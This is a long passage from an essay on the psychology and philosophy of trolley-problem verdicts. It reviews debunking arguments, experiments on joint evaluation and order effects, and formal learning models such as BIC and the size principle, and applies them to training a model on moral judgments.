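The premise that personal force doesn't matter morally in itself is easy to accept. Greene imagines a friend who telephones from the trolley tracks for moral advice. Nobody would reply that it depends on whether the friend has to push the man or can use a switch. Berker agrees that no reasonable philosopher would think it matters in itself whether an agent kills with bare hands or from a distance. But he doubts that so crude a distinction explains the verdict.

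Intention also influences people's judgments, as it did in the boxcar cases Cushman and colleagues tested. Someone who discounts personal force should therefore judge the footbridge case as people judge the trapdoor case. To judge the footbridge case as people judge the switch case, she would also have to discount the difference between means and side effects. Quinn, Kamm and many others think that difference matters, so a debunker cannot simply assume that it doesn't.

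Greene thinks our sensitivity to the difference between means and side effects may reflect the limits of how our minds work rather than a deep moral truth. On his account, the alarm is too limited to register the lives that the push would save.

Such a limit could count against either verdict. If the alarm doesn't respond to the five people, the push seems worse than it is. But if it doesn't respond to deaths that are not part of the agent's plan, turning the trolley seems better than it is, and people should be more troubled by the death of the man on the side track. Dale and Gawronski report that Greene raises the same question about personal force, asking whether people react too strongly when it is present, as in the footbridge case, or too weakly when it is absent, as in the switch case. The direct route alone cannot settle this, so he needs the indirect route to decide between approving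 of both acts and forbidding both.

Kumar and Campbell draw a more modest conclusion, which Butterfill quotes in *Lecture 06*. If what explains people's different responses to the two cases does not justify those responses, people should not draw a moral distinction between the cases. This would be a reason to treat the cases alike, but not to choose one verdict over the other.

### Losses and doing harm

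A similar dispute about the distinction between doing and allowing harm predates the first brain-scanning studies of trolley cases. It began with a well-known experiment on how wording affects choices, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People preferred the certain programme by three to one. When the experimenters described that same programme as one in which 400 people would die, the preference almost exactly reversed. People were more willing to gamble to avoid deaths than to save additional lives.

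People generally give more weight to losses than to equal gains they miss. Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical Intuitions and Psychological Theory*, applied this finding to a pair of cases from Quinn. In the first, a rescuer can save either five people from drowning or one person somewhere else, and most readers think he may save the five. In the second, he can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road, and most think he must not. Horowitz suggested that readers see the trapped man's death as a loss, because he would otherwise live, but the one drowning person's death as a missed gain. The extra weight given to losses could then explain the two verdicts without any moral distinction between killing and letting die.

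Kamm replied that the distinction between losing something and missing a gain does not match the distinction between harming and not aiding. If nobody helps a drowning man, he will lose the life he has. That is a loss, although a rescuer who goes elsewhere does not harm him. If readers thought only about losses, they should see a loss in both of Quinn's cases.

The comparison with the disease experiment is also imperfect, because both descriptions in that experiment refer to the same programmes, so people who change their preference must be wrong at least once. In Quinn's cases the rescuer does different things, and a person can consistently approve of one and condemn the other. To count Quinn's verdicts as errors, Horowitz needs the further premise that the difference between a loss and a missed gain does not matter morally. A defender of the distinction could accept her explanation and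 reply that taking away what someone has really is worse than failing to provide it.

### Intuition as social knowledge

Debunkers and their critics mostly ask whether the verdict against pushing is right about the act. The verdict could also be a sound response to something else, such as the character of a person who would push. Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, develops this possibility using a different view of intuition. He thinks people learn to understand their social world much as animals learn to find food, by building a mental model and testing its predictions against experience. A moral intuition can then draw on years of learning about people, even if the person who has it cannot explain it.

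Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, finds signs of such learning in small children. By age three or four, they question rules from people in authority if they think the rules are harmful or unfair.

Cushman has proposed a less flattering account of what people learn. Since violent shoving usually turns out badly, people attach a fixed negative value to it and feel it even when a shove would save five lives. Similarly, someone going down to the cellar to replace a dead light bulb may flip the light switch out of habit. Railton finds this account promising but doubts that it explains why the footbridge verdict persists. Habits fade when they stop being rewarded, yet philosophers who have studied trolley cases for years still feel that pushing is different.

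Railton therefore gave his ethics students some new cases:

- In Beckon, a large man stands beside the track and cannot see the trolley. The agent can save the five by beckoning to him, so that he steps into its path.
- In Wave, the agent can wave the five off the track, but another man will also see the signal and step in front of the trolley.
- In Bus, a suicide bomber is running towards a crowded bus. The agent can save the passengers by pushing a large man onto him as both leave the bus, which will kill the man as well as the bomber.

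He also asked whether the students would trust a friend or roommate more, less or the same after learning that they had acted. The table gives percentages from his most recent class, in which 33 to 45 students answered each question.

| Case | Thought the agent should act | Would trust the person more | Would trust the person less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85 | 26 | 18 |
| Wave | 87 | 20 | 13 |
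| Footbridge | 41 | 0 | 78 |
| Beckon | 42 | 0 | 79 |
| Bus | 70 | 41 | 20 |

Trust fits this pattern of verdicts better than personal force or the use of someone as a means, neither of which explains it. Students approved of beckoning, which involves no personal force, about as rarely as they approved of the footbridge push, but most approved of the push in Bus. In the loop case, 90 percent approved of turning the trolley, even though doing so uses someone as a means. Railton suggests that people imagine performing each act and notice how callous someone would have to be to go through with it. Beckoning is especially cold because it relies on the victim's trust.

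Railton does not offer these classroom polls as controlled experiments. The cases differ in many ways, and the students had seen how their classmates answered earlier questions. The students may also have distrusted people simply for doing what they thought was wrong. But 41 percent said that the agent should push, while only 21 percent said that their trust would stay the same and nobody said it would rise. If the same students answered both questions, at least a fifth of them approved of the push but would have trusted the person less.

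More careful experiments also show that people trust those who would push less than those who wouldn't. *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports five studies of how people see those who reject such sacrifices. Participants preferred them as social partners, rated them as more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them more in economic games.

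Some evidence suggests that the distrust is deserved. Railton cites several studies in which people who approved of pushing scored higher on measures of psychopathy, and others in which they showed less empathy or less aversion to harm. Another study found that approval rose with blood alcohol. But these are correlations across groups, and they don't show why a particular person approves of the push. She may not care about the man, or she may have concluded with regret that five deaths are worse than one.

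Railton does not claim that distrust proves the push wrong. By the end of his course, 56 percent of the students in one class thought the agent should push, and he says we cannot conclude from this that they are right. He argues that they could reach this view and still be correct to sense something amiss in a person who would push without hesitation. Singer similarly says that we might withhold praise from people who are capable of pushing, in case they push someone when it does not save lives.

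Railton also compares the trolley cases with a question about self-driving cars. At first, only 38 percent of his students wanted a car to swerve into a wall and kill its rider to save five pedestrians, although 82 percent wanted it to swerve if it would kill a bystander instead. He then asked whether they had imagined themselves inside or outside the car, and most said inside. When he repeated the question about the rider, support rose to 57 percent, and a week later to 63 percent. He suggests that the difference between the rider and bystander cases faded because nobody had to judge the psychology of a driver.

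### Discounting a cause in a learned model

A designer should remove a factor's influence from a learned model only if the factor doesn't matter morally, which can't be determined from records of what influences people. Presentation order obviously doesn't matter, and personal force almost as clearly doesn't. The designer could remove the influence of personal force by applying people's verdicts on the trapdoor case to the footbridge case as well. The model would then be more lenient about pushing but would still distinguish it from diverting the trolley. To remove that difference too, the designer would have to decide whether using someone matters morally.

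She could also try to get the moral premise from people by asking which features of a case ought to count. Most would presumably say that muscle power should not. But their answers would be moral judgments with causes of their own, and they could mislead the model about intention. People often cannot explain why they distinguish means from side effects, so a model that ignored every feature they failed to mention might drop a distinction they would defend if someone explained it to them. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that people learn many moral rules by sensible inference from examples. Showing that they learned this distinction that way would not help either, because the examples may have been mistaken.

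If Railton is right, the designer should also ask people separate questions about the act and the agent. A model that can only output "permissible" or "impermissible" has to treat distrust of a person who would push as a fact about the act. With separate questions, it could learn that some people approve of the push but would not trust the person who did it.

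## What people do when pressed to be consistent

People also face pressure to be coherent. When they judge the switch and footbridge cases side by side, which psychologists call joint evaluation, they can see that their verdicts differ and may change one to remove the difference. They may never notice it if they judge the cases on different days. Experiments on joint evaluation can show which verdicts people give up, and sometimes why.

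### Two trolleys and time for one switch

Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, recruited 300 people online and assigned them to three groups. The first group read a trapdoor case, in which dropping a man in front of a runaway boxcar would save five workers. The second read a switch case, in which diverting a boxcar onto a side track would kill one worker and save three. The third read both cases and had to imagine standing between the two sets of tracks during both emergencies, with time to throw one switch or neither.

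Among people who read only one case, 75.5 percent would divert the boxcar and 41 percent would drop the man. Among people who read both, 18.1 percent chose to divert, fewer than chose to drop the man (44.7 percent) or do nothing (37.2 percent).

The researchers designed the options to fit different principles. Dropping the man leaves four people dead, including the three on the other track. Diverting leaves six dead and doing nothing leaves eight. Someone who wants as few deaths as possible should drop the man, and someone who thinks killing is always wrong should do nothing. Only someone who accepts killing as a side effect but not as a means has a reason to prefer diverting. The researchers used a trapdoor instead of a push so that the options would not also differ in physical contact.

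Barak-Corren and colleagues think that a direct conflict makes people look for a principle they can state and defend. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, unlike the doctrine of double effect, which people seldom give as their reason for judging two cases differently. On this reading, that is why fewer people chose the option that only double effect supports when they compared the cases. The rest split between those willing to kill for the greater good and those unwilling to kill at all.

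A second experiment repeated the first with two new samples, asking one what they would do and the other what they should do, and found similar results. People who had read both cases then had to suppose that their chosen option was no longer available. Of the 62 who had first chosen to do nothing, 37 now chose to drop the man, which saved more lives, and 20 chose to divert. If they had first refused to act because they objected to killing, one might have expected them to divert, since that killing is less intentional.

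In the third experiment, 330 people judged how moral the acts were. People who read only one case rated diverting 6.04 out of 10 on average and dropping the man 5.00. People who read both cases compared the acts on a scale from −5 (dropping is much better) to 5 (diverting is much better). Their average was −0.45 (95 percent confidence interval −0.87 to −0.02), so the preference reversed, but only slightly.

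### How much the extra lives explain

Dropping the man saved two more lives than diverting, so people could choose it and still see a moral difference between the two acts. Suppose someone thinks that using a person as a means is as bad as one more death. She would count the four deaths from dropping the man as five, against six from diverting, so she would drop him. If both acts saved the same number of lives, she would divert.

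People who read only one case also had nothing to compare its numbers with. *Trolley problems in context* (Shallow, Iliev and Medin, 2011) describes a similar effect in pricing. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for a 10,000-word dictionary in very good condition than for a 20,000-word one in fair condition. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, since a word count is hard to judge without another to compare it with. The reversed ratings in the third experiment may have the same cause.

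To estimate how many people changed their minds about the acts themselves, we can assume that reading both cases changes nobody's view of either act, and that everyone who would drop the man would also divert. In the first experiment, 41 percent would then accept both acts, and they would drop the man because that saves more lives. Another 34.5 percent would accept only diverting and would do that, and the remaining 24.5 percent would do nothing. The table compares these expected percentages with the actual ones.

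| Sample | | Drop | Divert | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | Expected | 41.0 | 34.5 | 24.5 |
| | Actual | 44.7 | 18.1 | 37.2 |
| Second experiment, "would" | Expected | 41.4 | 46.1 | 12.5 |
| | Actual | 42.5 | 23.0 | 34.5 |
| Second experiment, "should" | Expected | 38.4 | 34.5 | 27.1 |
| | Actual | 45.6 | 18.9 | 35.6 |

The share of people who chose to drop the man is close to what we would expect if nobody had changed their mind. Support for diverting fell by 57 points in the first experiment, but about 41 of those points come from people who may have accepted both acts all along and chose the one that saved more lives.

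The extra lives do not explain why the group who would divert but not drop the man shrank by about half in all three samples. (If some people would drop the man but not divert, this group was larger to begin with and shrank by more.) In the first two samples, most of the people missing from the group did nothing, and in the third they divided about evenly between doing nothing and dropping the man. So this change was mostly towards prohibition.

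Even this change might not come from a principle. Barak-Corren and colleagues acknowledge that people may decline to act because they want to avoid a difficult choice. An experiment by Huebner and Hauser, which Shallow and colleagues mention, supports this possibility. Fewer people chose to act when the switch case had a second, identical side track, also with one person on it. It is hard to think of a principle that permits diverting a trolley onto one such track but forbids it when there are two to choose from.

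### How a third option affects the other two

Shallow and colleagues combined the two cases differently. They told 168 students about a single trolley heading for five people. Some students could push a man into its path, some could divert the trolley, and some could do either. Pushing always killed one person, while diverting killed either two or four. The students said how far they approved of each option, including doing nothing. The table gives the percentage who approved.

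| Options besides doing nothing | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 26 | – | 58 |
| Divert, killing two | – | 79 | 43 |
| Divert, killing four | – | 68 | 63 |
| Push, or divert and kill two | 12 | 23 | 74 |
| Push, or divert and kill four | 38 | 38 | 33 |

When diverting killed two people, adding the push as an option cut approval of diverting from 79 to 23 percent, and most students then approved only of doing nothing. This looks like people making their verdicts consistent by forbidding both acts, but approval of the push also depended on how many people diverting killed. It was 12 percent when diverting killed two and 38 percent when diverting killed four, although the push killed one person and saved five in both versions. Neither "do not kill" nor "save the most lives" explains the difference, because the push violates the first principle and satisfies the second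 in both versions.

Shallow and colleagues explain this result by a similarity effect known from consumer research. Suppose a buyer cannot decide between a cheap car and a fuel-efficient one. If the dealer adds a third car that resembles the efficient one, the two efficient cars compete with each other and the buyer becomes more likely to choose the cheap car. Likewise, a diversion that kills two competes with the push because their outcomes are nearly the same, while a diversion that kills four competes with doing nothing.

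The group given the push and the diversion that killed four had only 21 students, so its percentages are rough. Barak-Corren and colleagues also guarded against the effect by spacing their death tolls evenly at four, six and eight. But if Shallow and colleagues are right, the set of options people are given could produce some of what looks like a search for consistent principles. That set is no better a reason to change a moral verdict than the order in which someone reads the cases.

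### Equal numbers

Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, avoided the problem of unequal numbers by having each act kill one person and save five. The 336 participants, mostly Berkeley students, rated how permissible the acts were from 1 to 6. A third read the switch case, a third read the footbridge case, and a third read both before rating either.

People who read only one case gave the switch an average rating of 4.42 and the push 2.39. People who read both gave 4.20 and 2.63. Reading both cases therefore reduced the gap by about a quarter, lowering the higher rating and raising the lower one by almost the same amount. So with equal numbers, people did not clearly move towards approving of both acts or forbidding both.

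Lombrozo also measured participants' general moral commitments. She asked whether lying, stealing, murder, torture, assassination and forced sterilisation are each never permissible, permissible if the act does more good than harm, or obligatory in that case. Only participants who leaned towards judging acts by their consequences rated the two cases more alike when they read both. The others rated the cases about as differently as people who had read only one.

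This suggests that the principles people already hold affect how they respond to the comparison. But the more consequentialist participants lowered their rating of the switch as well as raising their rating of the push, and most still rated the two acts differently. Applying their principle alone would have raised their rating of the push and left their rating of the switch unchanged. They seem to have compromised between their two verdicts instead of deriving both from one rule.

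### Which case comes first

Judgments shift in a clearer direction when people compare the cases in sequence. In Lombrozo's experiment, people who read both cases gave the switch an average rating of 4.59 if it came first and 3.80 if it came after the push.

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found the same pattern in earlier studies. In one, 94 percent of participants approved of diverting the trolley when they judged that case first, but 78 percent did after judging the push. Just under half approved of the push in either order. In another, participants rated the switch case lower after judging two medical cases in which someone kills a healthy person to save five patients.

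Based on such results, Wiegmann and colleagues propose that people transfer a verdict from one case to the next when they condemned the act in the first, would normally approve of the act in the second, and see the two cases as alike in morally relevant ways. To test this, the researchers inserted three intermediate cases between the push and the switch, so that each case differed only a little from the one before. Their results largely confirmed that disapproval carries over and approval does not. So although philosophers can read such a series in either direction, it tends to persuade people only when it starts from the push.

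One explanation is that people are surer that pushing is wrong than that diverting is right, so when the verdicts seem to conflict, they revise the one they hold less firmly. On Campbell and Kumar's account of consistency reasoning, this is also what they should do. It is sensible if people tend to be more confident in the verdicts that are more likely to be right. But if their confidence about pushing comes from an emotional response to personal force, they may be changing the better judgment to fit the worse one.

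The asymmetry isn't complete, because approval also carries over from one case to the other, though more weakly than disapproval. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 1,418 people with graduate degrees, 497 of them in philosophy. Each judged the switch case and either a push or a trapdoor case, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating for diverting the trolley was 3.2 when people judged the switch case first and 4.2 when they judged it second. Pushing was rated 0.3 points less bad when judged second, and using the trapdoor 0.5 points less bad.

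People were also more likely to give the two cases exactly the same rating when the switch came second rather than first. The share who did rose from 24 to 45 percent for the push and the switch, and from 46 to 70 percent for the trapdoor and the switch.

Philosophers were no less susceptible to order effects than other people. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) had already found effects of similar size in both groups, and the later experiment found no level of expertise at which the effect shrank. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases alike when the switch case came first, and 56 percent did when it came second. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no less affected by the order. Later studies have confirmed order effects in philosophers, according to *Intuitive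 Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

These results matter when collecting moral judgments to train a model, because an annotator who works through many similar cases in one sitting compares them, even if the designer didn't intend it. If she sees a footbridge case early, she may judge later switch cases more harshly than she otherwise would have. The training data would then already treat the two cases more alike, with switch cases judged closer to prohibited, before the learner tried to make its own judgments coherent. A designer can reduce this effect by giving each annotator only one of a set of similar cases, or at least by randomising the order and recording it.

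### Thinking harder about each case

Comparing two cases gives people both a reason to think and a second verdict to match. Schwitzgebel and Cushman partly separated these by telling half of their participants to reflect. These participants had to consider arguments for and against each act, and how they would respond to variants of the case or different descriptions of it, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The instructions doubled the median time people spent on the first case, from 49 to 98 seconds.

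Participants who reflected were less likely to give the two cases the same rating: 39 percent did, compared with 54 percent of those without special instructions. Reflection made people judge the push and the trapdoor more harshly and had no detectable effect on their view of the switch. This is hard to reconcile with Greene's view that conscious reasoning favours saving the greater number, since on that view people who think longer should become more lenient about the push.

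This finding also counts against the idea that people distinguish the cases only because they have not thought about them. But a minute of extra thought is not much, and people may use it to find reasons for what they already believe. The instruction to imagine variants may also have prompted them to look for differences. Reflection did not reduce the order effect, so thinking longer did not simply make participants' judgments more stable.

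### Principles that people can state

Barak-Corren and colleagues argue that the distinction between means and side effects loses support when people compare cases because people cannot easily put it into words. They inferred this from people's choices and did not ask what principles people had in mind. They also mention that people may understand the distinction but find it unpersuasive.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman provide some evidence on this point, because they put the distinction into words themselves. After the cases, they asked participants to compare killing someone as a means of rescuing several people with killing someone as a side effect of the rescue. Between 59 and 62 percent of the philosophers said that killing as a means is worse, depending on which case they had read first, and so did between 51 and 58 percent of the others. When Cushman and colleagues asked people to explain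 their own verdicts, less than a third of the answers justified the difference between means and side effects. Many people who would not come up with the distinction therefore seem willing to accept it once somebody states it. (The two samples differed, since everyone in the later one had a graduate degree.)

Such agreement is not strong evidence for the distinction either, because people may adopt whichever principle fits the verdicts they have just given. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 percent of philosophers accepted double effect after reading the switch case before the push case, but only 46 percent did after reading them in the reverse order. The gap was wider when the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, had the same influence. Then 70 percent accepted double effect if both orders encouraged them to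 treat the paired cases differently, and 28 percent if both encouraged them to treat the cases alike. He suggests that philosophers were choosing principles to justify verdicts that the order had influenced.

The 2015 experiment did not reproduce the effect of order on philosophers' principles. It did find something similar among the other participants. After reading the push case, 60 percent accepted double effect, compared with 50 percent after reading the trapdoor case, even though the doctrine treats those two cases alike. The push merely widens the gap between people's judgments of the switch and footbridge cases, and double effect is a convenient explanation for that gap.

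People seem sometimes to adjust a verdict to fit a principle they can state, and sometimes to accept a principle because it fits their verdicts. One could test how much being able to state a principle matters by explaining double effect to some participants before they choose between the two rescues. If they chose to divert more often than other participants did, its distinction between intended and foreseen harm had lost support partly because people couldn't put it into words. If they did not, people probably care about that distinction less than their verdicts on each case alone suggest.

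A principle that is easy to state is not necessarily true. "Do not kill" is much easier to state than the doctrine of double effect, but it rules out killing even in self-defence. People can also judge correctly without being able to state the rule they follow. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", but few could give the rule for ordering adjectives. If they used only the rules they could state, they might wrongly accept both phrases. But prejudices are hard to defend in words too, so a person's inability to explain a judgement is poor evidence for or against it.

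People can also keep the wrong distinctions. When the switch came second in the 2015 experiment, 70 percent of people rated the trapdoor and the switch alike, but only 45 percent rated the push and the switch alike. Since the researchers had assigned the cases at random, it seems that about a quarter of people would rate dropping a man and diverting a trolley alike but still object more to pushing him. These people have given up the distinction between means and side effects, which many philosophers defend, but still object to the physical push, an objection hardly any philosopher defends.

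## What formal models of learning do with the pair

People who change one verdict to match another often cannot say why. Anyone who builds a formal model of learning has to specify how much simplicity counts and what the learner's score measures, and can then calculate how those choices affect when the model will treat the switch and footbridge cases alike. A rule can be "simple" because it has few adjustable numbers, covers few cases or has a short description, and a rule that is simple in one of these ways may not be simple in another.

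### Predicting people's answers

Suppose 80 percent of people approve of diverting the trolley and 30 percent approve of pushing the man. A learner could use one shared approval rate to predict answers about both cases. If it has equally many answers about each case, the best shared rate is 55 percent. It could instead use a separate rate for each case, which would predict better but require fitting one more number.

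The Bayesian information criterion weighs the better fit against the extra number. It starts from the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to people's actual answers. For each number the model has to fit, it then subtracts half the logarithm of the number of answers. The expected gain in fit depends on the entropy H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which measures how unpredictable an answer is when a share *p* of people approve. Using two rates instead of one gains

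H(0.55) − ½[H(0.80) + H(0.30)] ≈ 0.6881 − 0.5556 = 0.1325,

or about 0.133 nats per answer. (A gain of one nat makes the actual answers about 2.7 times as probable.)

With *n* answers, the gain is about 0.133*n* and the penalty is ½ ln *n*. At six answers the gain is 0.80 and the penalty is 0.90, so the criterion favours one shared rate. At eight answers, four about each case, the gain is 1.06 and the penalty is 1.04, so it favours separate rates. These gains are averages, and a particular set of answers can give a different result. If three of four people approved of diverting and two of four approved of pushing, the gain would be 0.27 and the learner would merge the cases.

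A learner with a few dozen answers will almost always keep separate rates for the two cases when they differ this much. In *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), the legal scholar John Mikhail reports that an early survey with 40 responses found a chi-square statistic of 29.0 for the difference between the cases. Half of that statistic approximates the gain in fit, so adding the second rate improves the fit by about 14 nats, compared with a penalty of 1.8. A strong initial preference for one rule only delays the result. In the example with rates of 80 and 30 percent, a learner that initially considered a shared rate a thousand times as probable would need about 70 answers instead of eight.

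A learner needs more answers to detect a smaller difference. Hauser and colleagues found approval rates of 56 and 72 percent for their two loop cases, and at those rates a learner needs about 190 answers before it separates them. With 100 answers about each pair of cases (50 per case), it would usually separate the switch from the footbridge but merge the two loops. It would then lose the comparison that best isolates the use of a person as a means, only because that effect is small.

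With very large datasets, the penalty hardly matters. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine website, in which an empty self-driving car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They point out that with this much data, standard criteria that penalise complexity will favour a more complicated model even if it predicts each answer only trivially better. Under the Bayesian information criterion, the penalty for one extra number would be 8.3 nats, so the learner would treat two cases with approval rates near 50 percent differently if those rates differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

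Such a learner could also easily preserve errors. In one Moral Machine dilemma, more than 99 percent of 649 participants let the car kill four people to spare a dog and three cats. Agrawal and colleagues suspected that this result was noise, because a neural network trained on the whole dataset predicted roughly the opposite. Comparing similar cases can expose an anomalous result like this one, but it would not expose the footbridge verdict, because people also object to pushing in similar stories, such as the one about the speedboat.

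The result also depends on how the designer scores predictions. Suppose the learner only has to guess whether each person approves, and gets a point for each correct guess. If the approval rates are 80 and 30 percent, a learner with one shared rate of 55 percent always guesses approval and is right 55 percent of the time. A learner with two rates guesses disapproval in the second case and is right 75 percent of the time. But the Moral Machine averages for the switch and footbridge cases were 81 and 51 percent. With these rates, the learner guesses approval in both cases whether it uses one rate or two, and is right 66 percent of the time, so keeping the 30-point difference does not improve its score.

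If the learner merges the cases, the mix of examples can determine whether it expects approval or disapproval of both acts. With equal numbers of answers about each case, the shared approval rate is 55 percent, so the learner expects approval. The rate falls to 42.5 percent when there are three footbridge answers for every switch answer, and the learner then expects disapproval.

### The size principle

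Suppose a friend has dice with six, seven, eight, nine and ten sides. She secretly picks one and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up below six. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, uses a game like this to explain a Bayesian result called the size principle. Among rules consistent with the examples seen, the one that covers the fewest possible cases gains the most support.

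Any of the dice could have produced these rolls. But a given number comes up with probability 1/6 on the six-sided die and 1/10 on the ten-sided one, so the 12 rolls favour the six-sided die by

(1/6)¹² ÷ (1/10)¹² = (10/6)¹² ≈ 459 to 1.

The evidence favors the six-sided die less strongly over the seven-sided die, by about 6 to 1. If all five dice were equally likely at the start, the six-sided die now has a probability of about 83 percent.

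Moral rules can be nested in the same way. Every case covered by a rule against breaking promises is also covered by a rule against breaking promises or allowing others to break them. If the wider rule covers twice as many cases, and the examples are drawn at random from the violations, each example of someone breaking her own promise doubles the odds in favour of the narrower rule, and ten multiply them by 1,024. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that children could use this size principle to learn rules narrower than utilitarian ones, even from scant and ambiguous evidence, without being told that a rule doesn't cover allowing others to do what it forbids.

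The researchers also tested how adults learn unfamiliar rules. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, participants saw examples in which someone broke a rule by acting in a way that caused an outcome. Participants then applied the rule to new acts that caused such outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent one. They learned that a rule covered omissions only when the examples included some.

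Participants inferred an act-based rule from just one example of a violation. Such a rule forbids producing an outcome but not allowing it to happen. If the wider rule covers only twice as many cases, one example favours the narrower rule by just 2 to 1, so participants may already have expected rules to be narrow. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people acquire this expectation from the rules they have already learned, most of which are act-based, though it could also be innate. They call such a general expectation about rules an overhypothesis.

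In their first experiment, some participants learned three rules against producing an outcome and others learned three rules against allowing one. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In another experiment, three rules against allowing had more influence than one. In the third, participants who had seen examples of laws that people can break by accident were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too. These results show that experience can change the expectation, though the original bias might still be innate. They also show that coherence between rules can favour distinctions, because a learner that has met many act-based rules will expect the next one to be act-based as well.

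An act-based rule against killing forbids the act in both trolley cases, so to judge the cases differently the learner needs a still narrower rule, against harming people intentionally. May explains that Nichols treats this distinction in the same way. If people object mostly to harms like making a classmate cry to create a diversion, and rarely to harms like making her cry as a side effect of setting off a fire alarm, the size principle favours a rule that covers only intentional harms.

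The learner also needs a reason to approve of the diversion, since an act that one rule does not forbid is not necessarily permitted. In *Rational rules* (Nichols 2021), this reason is the principle that whatever is not expressly prohibited is permitted, which people could also learn by statistical inference. Together, the narrow rule and this principle give the usual verdicts on the two cases. But they would also permit a bystander to turn a trolley away from one person and onto five, if he foresaw the deaths but did not intend them. The learner therefore needs a further rule about when an act does enough good to justify a harmful side effect.

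The size principle can also lead a learner to choose too narrow a rule. Suppose a child's examples of wrongful harm are six cases of hitting and pushing. A rule against harming people by personal force covers ten possible cases, a rule against harming them as a means covers 20, and a rule against all harm covers 40. The six examples favour the first rule over the second by 64 to 1, and over the third by 4,096 to 1. The child would condemn the push but not the trapdoor. A single example of someone poisoning a rival for money would rule out the narrowest rule. Objections to careless side effects would rule out a prohibition limited to intended harm. May notes that people often wrong each other without intending to, for example by leaving debts unpaid or forgetting birthdays.

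### Narrow rules and short rules

The narrowest rule that fits the examples may take longer to state than a broader one. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* describes a model by Frank and Tenenbaum of how infants learn patterns in groups of three syllables. With *S* different syllables, *S*² possible groups end in "di", and *S*² begin with a repeated syllable. Only *S* groups do both. An infant who hears only groups that fit both patterns should therefore adopt the longer, combined rule. With eight syllables, each example favours the combined rule over either part by 8 to 1.

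A simplicity prior can work against this. Suppose the rule "do not kill" needs ten fewer bits than "do not kill someone as a means", and a learner halves a rule's starting probability for each extra bit. The learner then initially assigns the shorter rule 1,024 times the probability of the longer one. If the longer rule covers half as many cases, each example doubles the odds in its favour. After ten examples the two rules are equally probable, and after eleven the longer one is more probable. So the learner forbids both trolley acts after a few examples but only the push after more than ten, even if every example is a killing that both rules condemn.

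People seem to favour narrow rules less strongly than this calculation suggests. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) told 480 adults about an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. Participants saw four members of one group break a rule, for example by wearing a ribbon, then judged whether the rule also applied to the other group and to a visitor.

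When the sampled group made up 20 percent of the island, the size principle favours a rule for that group alone by 625 to 1 (5⁴). At 80 percent, the ratio is only about 2.4 to 1. Participants restricted the rule to the sampled group in 54 percent of the trials that the researchers could classify when the group was the small minority, and in 43 percent when it was the large majority. Group size therefore affected their choices in the predicted direction, but much more weakly than the principle predicts. In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds also took account of group size, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everybody. Partington and colleagues conclude that both adults and children may lean towards inclusive rules.

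The size principle may not apply to a model trained on labelled cases. It assumes that examples are drawn from the violations, as when a parent objects to something a child has done. But a designer may choose the cases first and then ask annotators to label them. Every rule that forbids pushing then predicts the label "impermissible" for the footbridge case equally well, so the label does not favour narrower rules over broader ones. The learner has to rely on the acts that annotators permit, and their approval of the diversion counts directly against "do not kill".

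### What a narrow rule is evidence of

May objects that the evidence in these accounts is mostly what parents or society call a violation, which is not necessarily a good guide to ethics. The dice players can learn which die their friend rolled because the rolls depend on the die, but what parents object to depends on what the parents believe. A child whose parents complain about theft only when the victim belongs to their own community could reason well about the local rule and still come to believe, falsely, that stealing from outsiders is allowed.

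*Learning social rules* makes the related objection that moral rules should serve purposes and not be arbitrary. On this view, a person first learns a rule and then asks what it is for. It is hard to find a purpose for voting rights that applies to men but not to women, so restricting them to men looks like a mistake. The post suggests that most duty-based rules would not survive such questions. Nichols's book offers some defence by arguing that central parts of our moral systems help people attain common goals. May explains that act-based rules are easier to follow and enforce. A rule against using people might be useful for the same reason, but that would not show that using someone is wrong when it saves more lives.

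People can also widen a rule without being told to. May describes how many Americans came to love and respect relatives and friends who later came out as gay. They could not easily accept a daughter's relationship while rejecting others like it, and many resolved the inconsistency by accepting all of them. Here, treating similar cases alike corrected a narrow rule that earlier generations' examples would have supported. Whether the same is true of the trolley cases depends on whether using a person is a difference that matters, or one that doesn't, like whether a gay person is your own child or a stranger's.

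### When the footbridge verdict might be a bias

A learner that tries to find the right verdict has to consider that people's answers may be biased. Suppose it scores each act by how strongly the moral reasons support it, and relates that score to the act's approval rate, *p*, by setting the score equal to the log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. An approval rate of 80 percent then corresponds to a score of 1.39, and 30 percent to a score of −0.85.

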